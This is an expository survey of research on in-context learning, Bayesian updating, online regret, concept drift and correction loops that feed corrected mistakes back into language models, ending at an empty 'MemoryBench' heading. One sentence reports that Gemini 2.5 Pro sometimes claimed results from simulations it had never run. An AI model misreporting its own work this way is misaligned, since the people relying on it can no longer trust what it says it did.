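Suppose a Bayesian learner has seen two heads in two flips and gives heads a probability of 3/4 on the next flip. That probability will rise to 4/5 if the next flip is heads and fall to 3/5 if it is tails. Since the learner gives heads a probability of 3/4 and tails 1/4, the average of its possible new predictions is 3/4 × 4/5 + 1/4 × 3/5 = 3/4, the same as its current one. A Bayesian learner can't expect its own prediction to move in a particular direction, at least when the order of the data carries no information. This is called the martingale property. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found that language models violate it and concluded that their in-context learning isn't Bayesian.

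Later tests give a more mixed picture. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that models broadly followed Bayesian updates on coin flips, and that most errors came from bad priors. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) compared seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, against the formula above. The models usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller ones often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often became far too confident.

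Newer models update their beliefs more accurately if they can reason before answering. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) told models about invented protein types and how probable various experimental results were for each type, then asked them to update their beliefs as results came in. When they had to answer immediately, five open models, including the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, ended up giving the right protein a probability over 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian would. With reasoning turned on, the three models that supported it came close to the exact answer, and Gemma 4 found the protein as well as the ideal Bayesian did.

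In a harder version with no simple formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed when it could only reason, and it sometimes reported results from simulations it had never run. When it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal.

These results are impressive, but they don't answer the case against the Bayesian account of in-context learning, because the prompt included every probability the model needed. The model could apply Bayes' rule the way a statistics student would. An expert's corrections don't include those probabilities, and the model has to generate the possible rules itself.

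### Scoring a learner as it goes

A correction loop has to answer every case as it arrives, including the early ones when it knows little. Online learning is the branch of theory that studies this situation, and its main measure is regret:

regret after t rounds = the learner's mistakes − the mistakes of the best fixed strategy in hindsight

If a learner makes 23 mistakes in 100 rounds and the best fixed strategy would have made 15, its regret is 8. A good learner may have some regret early on, but its regret per round should approach zero.

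In the standard problem, several forecasters each predict a yes-or-no outcome, and the learner must work out whom to trust. The literature calls these forecasters "experts", but the term does not refer here to the expert who corrects a model. A classic solution, weighted majority, gives each forecaster a weighted vote and multiplies the weight by a fixed factor whenever that forecaster is right.

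*Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers* (Anand, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proves that a two-layer transformer with fixed weights can run this method for any number of rounds. The transformer stores the votes in a latent token, a vector that it updates after each round and reads in the next. The proof assumes an idealized form of attention and leaves out a normalizing step that real transformers have.

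They then trained a small GPT-2-style model with two layers and one latent token on sequences of up to 200 rounds, with four forecasters who were each right between 30% and 90% of the time. For comparison, they trained an otherwise identical model that could carry only a single vocabulary word from round to round.

After 1,000 rounds, regret was −21.1 for the model with the latent vector and 146.1 for the one with the word, compared with 4.9 for weighted majority and −27.9 for an ideal Bayesian learner. Regret can be negative because a learner can beat every individual forecaster by combining them, or by doing the opposite of what a bad one predicts. The researchers could also read each forecaster's running total of mistakes out of the latent vector. So a model with fixed weights can keep learning for far longer than its training sequences, provided it has somewhere suitable to store what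 it has learned.

People who reach a model through an API can't add latent tokens, but they can ask it to keep notes. The team gave DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, the same kind of problem for 100 rounds, with reasoning off. In one condition it saw the full history. In the other it saw the full history and also wrote itself a short note after each round. They described the task either as weather forecasting or in abstract terms. The average regret over 30 runs was:

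| Forecasters | Weather, no note | Weather, with note | Abstract, no note | Abstract, with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clearly the best | 12.7 | 7.7 | 13.9 | 7.6 |
| All about equally good | 8.5 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 6.0 |
| One nearly always wrong | 21.9 | 12.5 | 17.5 | 5.0 |

The notes contained only information already in the history, yet they reduced regret a lot in two of the three settings. When one forecaster was clearly the best, the model without notes did about as well as a simple vote or a rule that trusts whoever was right last time. With the weather wording, its notes often became running scores, such as 94 right out of 100 for forecaster B. These results support the idea of a playbook.

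However, individual runs varied widely, and writing a note also gave the model extra computation that it didn't otherwise have in this experiment. Notes might add less for a current model that reasons before each answer, since reasoning helped so much in the tests by Filbry and colleagues, but the experiment with DeepSeek-V3 doesn't show whether they do.

### When the right answer changes

A learner can have low regret and still fail seriously. Suppose an expert reviews alarms from one type of sensor. The first 40 are faults. Then the manufacturer changes the sensor, and the next 10 alarms are harmless. The best fixed answer over these 50 cases is "fault", with 10 mistakes. A learner that always predicts "fault" therefore has zero regret, even though it has been wrong about every alarm since the change.

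Two simple learners deal with this very differently. One weighs all the cases equally. With a uniform prior, the coin formula gives the probability that the next alarm is a fault:

(1 + 40) / (2 + 50) = 41/52, or about 0.79

The other keeps only the last 10 cases, and none of those is a fault:

(1 + 0) / (2 + 10) = 1/12, or about 0.08

The learner that uses every case will need 41 harmless alarms before it rates "no fault" as more likely, while the one with the short memory needed only six. But the short-memory learner no longer uses the other 40 cases, so it loses any information in them that still holds. It is also less reliable when nothing changes. If the share of alarms that were faults stayed at 80%, its estimate would typically be off by about 10 percentage points through chance alone, roughly twice the error of an estimate from 50 cases.

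A better learner would estimate when the change happened. With uniform priors on the rates, a sequence of 40 faults followed by 10 harmless alarms is over a billion times more likely if the fault rate changed after case 40 than if it stayed constant. If the learner assumes exactly one change at an unknown time, and averages over the possible times weighted by how well each explains the data, the probability of a fault is about 0.09. This is close to the short-memory answer but doesn't require choosing a window of 10 in advance.

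Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026) prove in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* that a transformer with fixed weights can approximate this kind of averaging as closely as desired when a straight-line relationship changes once. Their construction needs more attention heads (parallel parts of an attention layer) when there are more points at which the change could happen. If the model knows when the change happens, one head is enough for that step. They also trained small GPT-2-style models on sequences of 30 examples with one change, and the models performed about as well as the ideal method.

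This suggests that an expert should record when a rule changed as well as the new answer. If the corrections are undated, the model has to infer which ones are obsolete. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) describes the context as "a time-stamped record" that may come from different regimes. But the proof shows only that some transformer can handle this, and a language model trained on ordinary text may never have learned to. The recency bias described earlier would push it toward the newest answers whether or not anything had changed.

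*Recall or Relearn?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an old pattern returns, as it would if the old sensor came back. It used TabPFN v2, a transformer that predicts from labeled rows of a table in its context. When the context contained just the most recent rows, the model got 17% to 51% of the next cases right after the pattern returned. With stored rows from the pattern's earlier appearance, it got at least 99% right. Clearing the context whenever a change was detected gave 81% to 88%, because these patterns were quick to relearn.

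Each stored segment also had to contain rows from only one pattern. When the boundaries between segments were off by 200 rows, so that some segments mixed two patterns, a gain of 3.1 percentage points over clearing the context became a loss of 3.7 points. TabPFN isn't a language model, but the same approach could work for a correction store. The firm would file old corrections under the conditions in which they applied and bring them back when those conditions returned.

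### A lifetime of corrections

All this assumes there is room for the record. McDermott, Heath and Parhi (2026), in *Position*, argue that eventually there won't be. They want AI systems that learn throughout their working lives, and a human lifetime might amount to millions or even trillions of tokens. Their argument goes like this:

1. Standard attention keeps a record of every token it has read, in what engineers call a key-value cache. The cache grows with the context, and so does the work of producing each new token.
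2. Hardware is finite, so at some point the system must throw tokens away or compress them.
3. Throwing tokens away fails when the answer depends on the whole history.
4. The system therefore has to merge its experience into a fixed number of parameters, which it keeps updating as it runs.

For the third step, they give a series of assignments: x is 5, y is x + 5, x is now 3, and z is y + x. The correct value of z is 13. A system that has dropped the third assignment will get 15, even if it retains the others perfectly.

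The parameters in the fourth step aren't the model's pretrained weights. They belong to a small memory inside the attention layer, which the system trains while it reads. For each token, attention produces a key k, which serves as an address, and a value v, the content to store there. The simplest such memory is a matrix θ, with the update

θ (new) = θ (old) + v kᵀ

The matrix stays the same size no matter how many tokens go in. More advanced versions use a small neural network as the memory and train it by gradient descent as the text comes in. This would make a correction loop harder to distinguish from continual learning, since part of the model would change while most of it stayed frozen.

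The first two steps seem hard to dispute, because no fixed amount of memory can hold an unlimited record exactly. The fourth follows less clearly, because text can be compressed too, as DeepSeek-V3 did when it reduced 100 rounds to four running scores. McDermott and colleagues reply that external memory can preserve experiences but can't by itself turn them into reusable internal structure, and that an agent can't reread a lifetime of notes every time it acts. This is a fair point about a raw archive but less convincing against a short playbook that a model keeps revising, although careless rewrites can lose information too.

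The argument also concerns a much longer stream of corrections than most loops will produce. An expert who made 20 short corrections every working day would take about two and a half years to fill a million-token window, and retrieval could extend that period much further. Answer quality might decline long before then, which experiments would have to test.

Compressing information into parameters also has drawbacks. A matrix can keep only a limited number of associations apart, and McDermott and colleagues note that simple updates can overwrite old information and cause catastrophic forgetting. A correction loop avoids this problem. McDermott and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers have mostly tested these methods on models of around 8 billion parameters, far smaller than DeepSeek-V3.

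## Experiments that feed corrected errors back to the model

Few experiments have tested a complete correction loop, where the stored corrections come from the model's own mistakes. Lee and colleagues at Hitachi tried it with a simulated air-conditioning system, and in most of their setups accuracy fell and stayed low. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Corrective In-Context Learning*, tried something similar with text classification and found that showing models their corrected mistakes made their answers worse. In both experiments, a detail of the design probably explains much of the decline.

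### The air-conditioning experiment

The simulator produces readings from nine sensors, such as indoor temperature, airflow and compressor power. For the feedback loop, Lee and colleagues generated 20 days of hourly readings with one type of fault, a blocked filter. A blockage reduces airflow, warms the air coming back from the rooms and makes the compressor draw more power. At first the fault recurred at regular intervals, lasting no more than a day each time and varying in severity. The data ended with a long stretch without faults, followed by one last blockage.

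GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4.1-nano received the readings either raw or summarized as averages, ranges and trends, and had to classify the latest hour as normal or abnormal. The filter blockages were simulated, so the correct labels were available and stood in for an expert. After each learning cycle, software added the model's predictions and the true labels from that cycle to the next prompt.

In most setups, accuracy fell during the early cycles. The faults stopped in the fourth cycle, and from then on accuracy was close to zero because the models kept reporting faults that weren't there. Only GPT-4o with raw readings recovered. Its accuracy also fell at first, but it started rising in the fourth cycle and eventually reached 100%. The model then misclassified the last fault as normal operation.

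Lee and colleagues interpret the decline as growing confusion. They suspect the one recovery came from matching patterns in the input rather than from learning. But another test in the same paper suggests a simpler explanation for the decline.

### An alarm that was almost always on

That test had no feedback. It used ten days of readings with three types of fault. The best setups of both models scored 0.73 on precision (the share of alarms that were real faults), 0.99 on recall (the share of real faults that set off an alarm) and 0.73 on accuracy (the share of all windows, or stretches of readings, that the model judged correctly).

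These three numbers are enough to work out how often the model raised an alarm. Write p for the share of windows that really contained a fault, and f for the share that the model flagged. Precision × f and recall × p both give the share of windows with a correct alarm, so

f = recall × p / precision = 0.99p / 0.73 = 1.356p

The model's errors are the faults it missed, 0.01p, plus its false alarms, 1.356p − 0.99p = 0.366p. Together they must equal the 27% of windows it got wrong:

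0.376p = 0.27, so p = 0.718 and f = 1.356 × 0.718 = 0.97

The model therefore flagged about 97% of all windows. Out of every 100 windows, about 72 contained a fault and 28 didn't, and the model flagged 71 of the faulty ones and 26 of the normal ones. Flagging every window would have given an accuracy of 72%. When GPT-4o received 48 hours of readings instead of 36, its precision was 0.72, its recall 1.00 and its accuracy 0.72, the same scores it would get by flagging every window.

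The prompt's instruction to look for sudden spikes and unusual patterns may have encouraged this, because healthy equipment also produces them. In one false alarm, airflow, cooling and compressor power all rose together, and the model diagnosed a probable malfunction. Lee and colleagues note that an expert would expect high airflow during peak demand.

Now suppose the models in the loop were just as quick to raise an alarm. If a share s of the hours in a cycle contain a fault, and the model flags 97% of hours no matter what, then

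accuracy = 0.97s + 0.03(1 − s)

For hypothetical cycles with faults in 40%, 20% and 0% of the hours, this gives accuracies of 41%, 22% and 3%, even though the model's behavior never changes. This could explain the near-zero scores once the faults stopped, and possibly some of the earlier fall, without any growing confusion.

The feedback still did not help. During the quiet stretch, the prompts filled up with cases where the model had predicted a fault and the true label was normal. Repeating the latest true label would have scored close to 100%. GPT-4o with raw readings may have done this, which would explain both its recovery and the missed fault at the end. Like the short-memory learner in the sensor example, it would have adapted quickly and lost what it had learned from earlier cases. Raw readings may also have made the models less likely to predict faults from the start. By the same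 calculation, GPT-4.1-nano flagged about 84% of windows in one setup with raw data.

### What the experiment leaves open

Lee and colleagues report no control run without feedback, so readers cannot tell whether the corrections made the models worse, made no difference, or helped a little while the mix of cases got harder. They also report no repeat runs, although the models' answers vary between runs at the default settings they used.

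They chose accuracy because the usual alternative, F1, which combines precision and recall into one number, drops to zero when there are no faults to find. But in those periods, a model that always answers "normal" gets 100% accuracy. A better method is to score faulty and normal windows separately and average the two. In the test without feedback, that would have given about 99% on faulty windows and 7% on normal ones, for an average of 53%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

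The corrections were also much less informative than an expert's could be. The label "normal" shows that the model was wrong about an hour of high airflow, but not that hot weather explains the airflow. An expert could have written a one-line rule that a blocked filter means low airflow together with high compressor power. The experiment doesn't test a feedback loop that includes reasons or a playbook.

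The experiment also covers only one recurring fault and two older models. Stronger models might do better. GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.59 at naming the type of fault, while GPT-4.1-nano reached only 0.44. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test models with more explicit reasoning, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with one since.

### Showing the wrong answer next to the right one

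Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense ran a control on 17 datasets, with tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews and detecting hate speech. They tested four models with 6 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 and GPT-J. Every prompt contained eight examples. In the plain version, each example was a text with its correct label. The corrective version also showed the label the model had predicted for that text when given the other seven examples.

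They varied how many of these eight predictions were wrong (zero, two, four, six or eight) and ran every combination with five random seeds. They scored the results with macro-F1, which averages F1 over the labels so that rare labels count as much as common ones.

When none of the predictions was wrong, the two versions scored about the same. With two or more wrong, the corrective version did worse by a statistically significant margin. The difference was tiny with two wrong predictions, where Llama 3.1's scores in the two versions were within one point of each other on 16 of the 17 datasets. With all eight wrong, the corrective version's scores were much lower. On AG News, which involves sorting news stories into four topics, Llama 3.1 scored 83.6 with plain examples and 13.5 with corrective ones.

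Random guessing on AG News would score about 25. A model that could not tell the categories apart should score close to that, so a much lower score suggests a systematic error.

### Learning to change the answer

The corrective prompt didn't just show past mistakes. It also showed the model's own prediction for the new text, and asked for the correct label. For the repair firm, such a prompt would look like this:

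```
Report: Water is dripping from the radiator in the hall.
Predicted crew: plumbing
Correct crew: heating

Report: The display on the boiler has gone dark.
Predicted crew: electrical
Correct crew: heating

Report: The kitchen tap is dripping.
Predicted crew: plumbing
Correct crew:
```

In every example, the correct crew differs from the predicted one, so the model can also learn from the prompt that its predictions are always wrong. A model that learns this will send the tap to another crew, even though plumbing is the right one.

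This explanation is easy to check on datasets with two labels. If the model's first answers have accuracy a, always switching to the other label gives an accuracy of 1 − a. The table compares 1 − a with the actual scores on four two-label datasets when all eight predictions were wrong. The subtraction is exact for accuracy and approximate for macro-F1.

| Dataset | Llama 3.1, plain | 100 minus plain | Llama 3.1, corrective | Qwen2.5, plain | 100 minus plain | Qwen2.5, corrective |
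|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR | 91.1 | 8.9 | 8.0 | 84.3 | 15.7 | 14.9 |
| MR | 81.8 | 18.2 | 14.8 | 90.2 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| SST-2 | 86.0 | 14.0 | 12.9 | 90.6 | 9.4 | 9.9 |
| Subj | 82.4 | 17.6 | 15.2 | 84.4 | 15.6 | 14.6 |

The match is very close, though looser on datasets where the plain version was already near chance. These numbers suggest that the models still understood the task well but had also learned from the examples to change the answer. They could hardly have gotten so many answers wrong otherwise. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense conclude instead that the corrections disrupted the models' understanding.

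The rule was a reasonable inference from a misleading sample. A model that is right 90% of the time would average less than one mistake in eight random cases, so a prompt with eight mistakes greatly exaggerates how unreliable it is. A correction store that holds only mistakes does the same. This is dangerous if the designer asks the model to answer first and then revise its answer using the store. Leaving the first answer out of the prompt removes the cue.

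DBpedia, which has 14 topic labels, was an exception to the general pattern. When half the predictions were wrong, the corrective version beat the plain one by 4 points for Llama 3.1 and 7 for Qwen2.5. Eight plain examples can show at most eight of the 14 labels, while corrected examples show two labels each. The wrong predictions may therefore have helped by revealing more of the allowed answers, but this is a guess.

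### Are mistakes better examples?

Another result from the same experiment avoids this problem, because the plain prompts never showed the model's predictions. The researchers compared plain prompts built from texts the model had gotten right with ones built from texts it had gotten wrong. Using the texts it had gotten wrong gave no consistent gain, and some models did slightly worse, even though correction loops rely on the idea that mistakes are more instructive.

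The average combines gains on some tasks with losses on others. When all eight examples were former mistakes instead of former successes, Llama 3.1 dropped from 91.6 to 86.0 on SST-2, a set of film reviews. But it rose from 39.4 to 54.7 on the sentiment of poems and from 21.2 to 41.0 on attitudes to atheism in tweets. Scores on those two tasks varied by around ten points between seeds, and Qwen2.5 hardly changed on either. Still, mistakes may be useful where a model already does badly. Some labels in the poem and tweet datasets are much rarer than others, and the texts a model gets right may mostly have the common labels.

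For a firm paying an expert, this suggests that a corrected mistake isn't necessarily worth more than any other case with a reliable answer. The repair firm might be an exception, because its mistakes reveal a custom that ordinary reports don't. The examples in the experiment were also chosen at random, and retrieval might have made the mistakes more useful.

A preliminary run with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gave results similar to those of the small models. As with the air-conditioning study, no one seems to have repeated the experiment with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

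### Wrong solutions in mathematics

A wrong solution to a math problem shows where the reasoning went wrong, unlike a one-word wrong label. In *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025) gave seven models eight math problems, each with a wrong solution followed by a correct one. The prompt for a new problem didn't include the model's own first attempt, so it contained no cue to change an answer.

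Across models and tasks, these examples usually worked better than correct solutions alone. With Llama 3 70B, accuracy on new problems rose from 91.8% to 93.3% for grade-school problems and from 43.9% to 48.4% for much harder ones. But one version of the 35-billion-parameter Command R fell from 63.1% to 60.5% on new grade-school problems, even though its accuracy at fixing wrong solutions to such problems rose from 17.2% to 31.1%. It makes sense that seeing mistakes next to their corrections would help most with correcting other mistakes.

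Adding a written explanation of each error lowered performance on average. An expert's reasons may still be useful, because a capable model can often work out why a calculation is wrong, but not why a firm has a particular custom. The wrong solutions also came from older Llama models, so in most cases the models weren't given their own mistakes.

*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 newer reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, by showing them one or two wrong solutions to a problem and asking them to check these before solving it themselves. With one wrong solution in the prompt, average accuracy over four sets of competition math problems fell by about 3 percentage points for GPT-5, just under 2 for Gemini 3 Pro, and 33 for the small open model GPT-OSS-20B.

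Telling models that the solution was wrong did not remove the effect. The researchers examined it with the Game of 24, a puzzle in which players combine four numbers to make 24. Each answer is a small tree of arithmetic steps, so the researchers could count how many edits separate one answer from another. After seeing a wrong answer, the models produced answers that were structurally closer to it than the ones they gave without it, so a model can reuse part of a solution even when told it is wrong.

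*Pigeonholing* (2026) finds a related weakness in conversations. It compares how reliably a model solves each problem on its own with how reliably it solves the same problem after mistakes earlier in the conversation. For GPT-4.1, the correlation after two of its own mistakes was only 0.13, so it was not much more likely to solve a problem it normally got right than any other. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the correlation was 0.52. Newer models seem to resist wrong answers better, but showing a model wrong answers is still a risk, and the evidence that it helps is mixed.

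### Repairing an answer and learning for the next one

Cheng and colleagues had the models retry the same problem. Much research on feedback does this, and it is easy to mistake the results for evidence about correction loops. Write x for a case, ŷ for the model's wrong answer, c for the feedback or correction and x′ for a different case. Then:

repair gain = accuracy on x given x, ŷ and c − accuracy on x given x and ŷ

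transfer gain = accuracy on x′ given x, ŷ and c − accuracy on x′ alone

A model may repair its answer to x just by copying, because the correction can contain the right answer. If the dispatcher tells the model that the radiator goes to heating, the model can fix that report without learning anything about the boiler pump. A correction loop needs the model to transfer what it learns to x′, whose answer the correction normally doesn't contain.

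Current models can fix most errors in a response when feedback explains how. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors, such as a reversed condition in a program, in responses to 500 difficult questions, mostly about code and math. They then asked models to improve the responses, with or without feedback explaining how to fix the error. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without it.

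Less detailed feedback still helped. Telling the model only that something was wrong raised the rate by about 3 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 10 for Qwen3-8B. Naming the problem without giving the solution raised it by about 6 and 17 points, respectively. With comments from real users, Gemini 3 Flash resolved 89% of the issues, up from 70%. These figures are less certain because the model that did the scoring agreed with a human annotator much less on the real conversations than on the planted errors.

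The same experiment suggests that a model may be a poor judge of whether a correction loop works. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took the planted errors that Gemini 3 Flash had fixed only with feedback, and asked the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro whether the response with the error or the repaired one was better. It chose the repaired one only 54.6% of the time. If a model can't find an error on its own, a similar model acting as judge may not notice that the error has been fixed. A firm that uses a model to score its loop could therefore miss the improvements that came from its expert, so the expert should check at least a sample of the responses.

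None of this measures transfer, because every correction applied to the response the model was revising. *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (Tu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough comparison of repair and transfer on six benchmarks in math, coding and science. Eight reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, attempted each problem repeatedly, with all their earlier attempts at it in the prompt. In other runs, the prompt instead contained examples or lessons from different problems.

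Averaged over the benchmarks, the models scored about 67% when they retried without feedback, 71% with their own critiques and 79% with external feedback on whether an answer was correct or how their code had run. With material from other problems, they scored only 62% to 64%, about the same as with no examples and their reasoning effort set to high.

The comparison between repair and transfer is unfair, even though the results appear to show strong repair and almost no transfer. The retry scores are the best of 20 rounds, and even a model that learned nothing would benefit from 20 chances. The outside feedback can also reveal the answer. On GPQA Diamond, a science test with four options per question, the models reached 99.5% when told after each attempt whether they were right, but three wrong guesses are enough to identify the answer by elimination.

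Tu and colleagues also ran a useful control, in which the feedback was always "correct" or always "incorrect", whatever the model had answered. It therefore contained no information about the answer. These are the best scores over 20 rounds, in percent:

| Feedback | GPT-5 mini, AIME 2025 | o4-mini, AIME 2025 | GPT-5 mini, GPQA | o4-mini, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own critique | 93.3 | 91.1 | 79.9 | 78.8 |
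| Always "correct" | 90.0 | 73.3 | 79.3 | 75.8 |
| Always "incorrect" | 91.7 | 83.3 | 79.3 | 72.7 |

AIME 2025 is a math competition with 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. For GPT-5 mini, empty feedback worked almost as well as a real critique, so most of its success must have come from its own ability and the repeated attempts. For o4-mini, the content of the feedback mattered much more. Being told it was always right hurt it most in math, perhaps because it had no reason to look for errors.

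A firm could misjudge a correction loop in the same way. If the model gets extra attempts along with its corrections, or if the firm reports only the best cycle, the score can rise even if the corrections don't help. The comparison should use new cases, allow one answer per case, and fix the number of cycles in advance.

The weak results from other problems don't rule out transfer either. Competition problems have little in common, and models like GPT-5 can already use most of the general strategies that a solved problem could demonstrate. Corrections about a firm's own customs could transfer better. Tu and colleagues note that their gains come from reusing context rather than true learning.

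### Training models to use corrections

Developers can also train models to make better use of feedback. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) first tests how well existing models use it. A model playing the student attempted a hard problem. If it failed, a model playing the teacher gave a hint without revealing the answer. The teacher had access to the solution or the results of hidden tests. GPT-5 made better use of the hints than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but both still failed many problems after several rounds. The teacher gave away the solution in only about 0.3% of cases, so copying can't explain much of the progress.

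The team then trained students on such conversations with reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behavior. A student earned the reward if it reached the right answer within a limited number of turns. The teacher could be a copy of the student rather than a stronger model, because its advantage came from seeing the solution.

After this training, Gemini 2.5 Flash did nearly as well as the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on HardMath2, a set of difficult math problems, when both received hints. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single attempts improved its use of feedback only slightly. The training used only math problems, but the trained models also got better at using feedback in coding and logic puzzles. Untrained models often repeated their first answer after a hint, while the trained ones were more likely to change it.

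This suggests that some failures to learn from corrections come from how developers train models, and that future models may need less help from prompt design. The training changes the weights, but it only has to happen once, and a firm could then benefit from it while keeping the weights fixed.

However, the skill that carried over from math to coding was using a hint about the problem the student was working on. Training for a correction loop would have to reward the student for using a correction from one case on the next, where the same lesson applies but the answer is new.

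## Experiments on long streams of tasks with stored feedback

Researchers test whether stored feedback helps with later cases by running a model through hundreds or thousands of cases in sequence and saving feedback as it goes. Performance improved greatly in some of these experiments and hardly at all in others. The difference seems to depend mostly on what was stored and how often similar cases came back.

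### MemPrompt

Madaan and colleagues ran some of the first such tests with GPT-3. In MemPrompt, their system for storing and retrieving clarifications, the model generated an interpretation of each question along with its answer, and a simulated user corrected the interpretation if it was wrong.

In one test, users asked for synonyms, antonyms, homophones, definitions or example sentences, and phrased each request in many ways. Without stored feedback, GPT-3 interpreted 37% of the requests correctly. Filling the prompt with the latest clarifications raised this to 80%, and retrieving the most relevant one raised it to 98%. Retrieval also cost about a third as much, because its prompts were shorter. On word-unscrambling tasks, the two methods did about equally well (91% and 90%, up from 77%).

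The users didn't have to correct every mistake. In a test on moral judgments, runs in which users gave feedback less often improved more slowly but caught up as the store filled.

Errors on the word tasks were unusually easy to fix, though. Users could ask for only five things, and GPT-3 could already produce synonyms, so the system only had to match a new phrasing to an old one. Moral judgments with written feedback were harder, and the score rose only from 34.4 to 45.2. With an ordinary search method in place of the specially trained one, it reached 38.5.

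In one failure, a user felt great that a high-school ex was less pretty than before, and the system retrieved a note about looking at someone's social media, although the relevant principle was about judging people by their looks.

### StreamBench

Wu and colleagues' StreamBench benchmark tests the same idea on a wider range of tasks. It has seven datasets with 750 to 2,147 cases each. Three involve writing database queries, and the others cover Python programming, software tools, medical diagnosis and questions that require several documents. The main experiments used GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, which were small commercial models in 2024.

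The researchers compared four ways of using the benchmark's right-or-wrong feedback:

- GrowPrompt shows the model its latest cases, with its answers and a line stating whether each was correct.
- MemPrompt, in this version, stores all such records and retrieves the ones most similar to the new case.
- Self-StreamICL also retrieves similar cases, but stores only those the model got right.
- MAM-StreamICL works like Self-StreamICL, except that three models take turns answering and share one store.

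The table gives the percentage of correct answers over the whole stream, including the early cases when the store was nearly empty. Except for the shared store, the figures are averages over the three models.

| Method | Medical diagnosis (DDXPlus) | Python (DS-1000) | Database queries (Spider) | Multi-document questions (HotpotQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 52.9 | 37.7 | 67.9 | 48.5 |
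| Fixed correct examples | 61.0 | 33.3 | 68.6 | 53.1 |
| GrowPrompt | 55.1 | 33.8 | 69.9 | 51.4 |
| MemPrompt | 54.0 | 35.5 | 70.8 | 52.6 |
| Self-StreamICL | 70.6 | 41.3 | 74.6 | 54.8 |
| MAM-StreamICL | 83.5 | 43.1 | 75.7 | 55.2 |

Self-StreamICL, which stores only correct answers, beat both methods that also kept wrong ones on all seven datasets. In medical diagnosis, it gained almost 18 points over using no examples, while MemPrompt, which keeps wrong answers, gained about one. Self-StreamICL also beat fixed examples by almost 10 points in diagnosis. Fixed examples already show the model what an answer should look like, so this gain can't have come only from learning the format. With GPT-3.5, Self-StreamICL did this with slightly fewer input tokens.

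On the Python tasks, both methods that kept wrong answers scored below the version with no examples, but most of that drop came from GPT-3.5. Its score fell from 41.5% to 27.2% with GrowPrompt and 29.4% with MemPrompt, while Claude 3 Haiku's rose from 38.4% to 41.0% and 41.5%, respectively. A fixed set of correct examples also lowered GPT-3.5's score, so the wrong answers were probably not the only cause of its drop.

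### Why wrong answers didn't help

Self-StreamICL leaves out both the wrong answers and the line of feedback that MemPrompt includes, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of wrong answers. To do that, Wu and colleagues reran GrowPrompt and MemPrompt with either only the correct answers or only the incorrect ones, and kept the feedback line. The models did consistently better with only correct answers than with no examples. When given only incorrect answers, they did worse than with the full mix, and sometimes worse than with no examples.

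One reason may be that the feedback on wrong answers contained so little information. There are 49 possible diagnoses, so ruling one out still leaves 48, whereas feedback that an answer is right settles the case. The model may also have imitated the wrong answers, as seems to have happened in some experiments in the previous section.

An expert's correction is much stronger feedback because it turns a failure into a usable example. GPT-3.5 got 66.2% of the 1,764 diagnoses right with Self-StreamICL, so its store held about 1,170 cases by the end. The model learned nothing from the other 600 or so, which are the cases where it most needs help. An expert would have supplied the right diagnosis for those too. StreamBench's results are therefore not evidence that corrected mistakes are useless, and they probably underestimate what a good correction loop could do on these tasks.

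Results with the shared store support this view. The three models had different weaknesses. GPT-3.5 recognized acute sinus inflammation well but struggled with the chronic form, which Claude 3 Haiku could diagnose. With a shared store, GPT-3.5 could retrieve correct answers to the kinds of cases it usually got wrong, much as it would with expert corrections.

In a further test, the three models still took turns, but the store held only one model's correct answers. Accuracy was 65.3% with GPT-3.5's answers, 72.1% with Gemini 1.0 Pro's and 81.5% with Claude 3 Haiku's. The last figure is close to the 83.5% from the fully shared store, so most of the benefit may have come from access to the strongest model's answers. Claude 3 Haiku got only 60.4% of the diagnoses right without examples, so an expert who is right far more often could be an even better source.

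### Shuffled cases and new topics

Wu and colleagues shuffled the cases in five ways on five of the tasks to check whether the results depended on a lucky order. The ranking of the methods stayed mostly the same, and the two that kept only correct answers still ranked highest.

The researchers also tested a stream whose topic changed. BIRD, one of the database datasets, has questions about 11 databases, which the main experiment mixed together. For this test, they grouped the questions by database, so the model finished one database before starting the next. Self-StreamICL did about as well as it had on the mixed stream. GPT-4o went from 42.6% to 43.1%, and Claude 3 Haiku from 37.6% to 36.6%.

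This shows that the method works on new subjects, but it doesn't test concept drift. A correct query for the first database is still correct after the questions move to the second, so nothing in the store becomes false. For the repair firm, the equivalent would be a month of boiler reports followed by a month of roof reports. The thermostat problem is harder because the old correction looks relevant but is wrong.

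### MemoryBench

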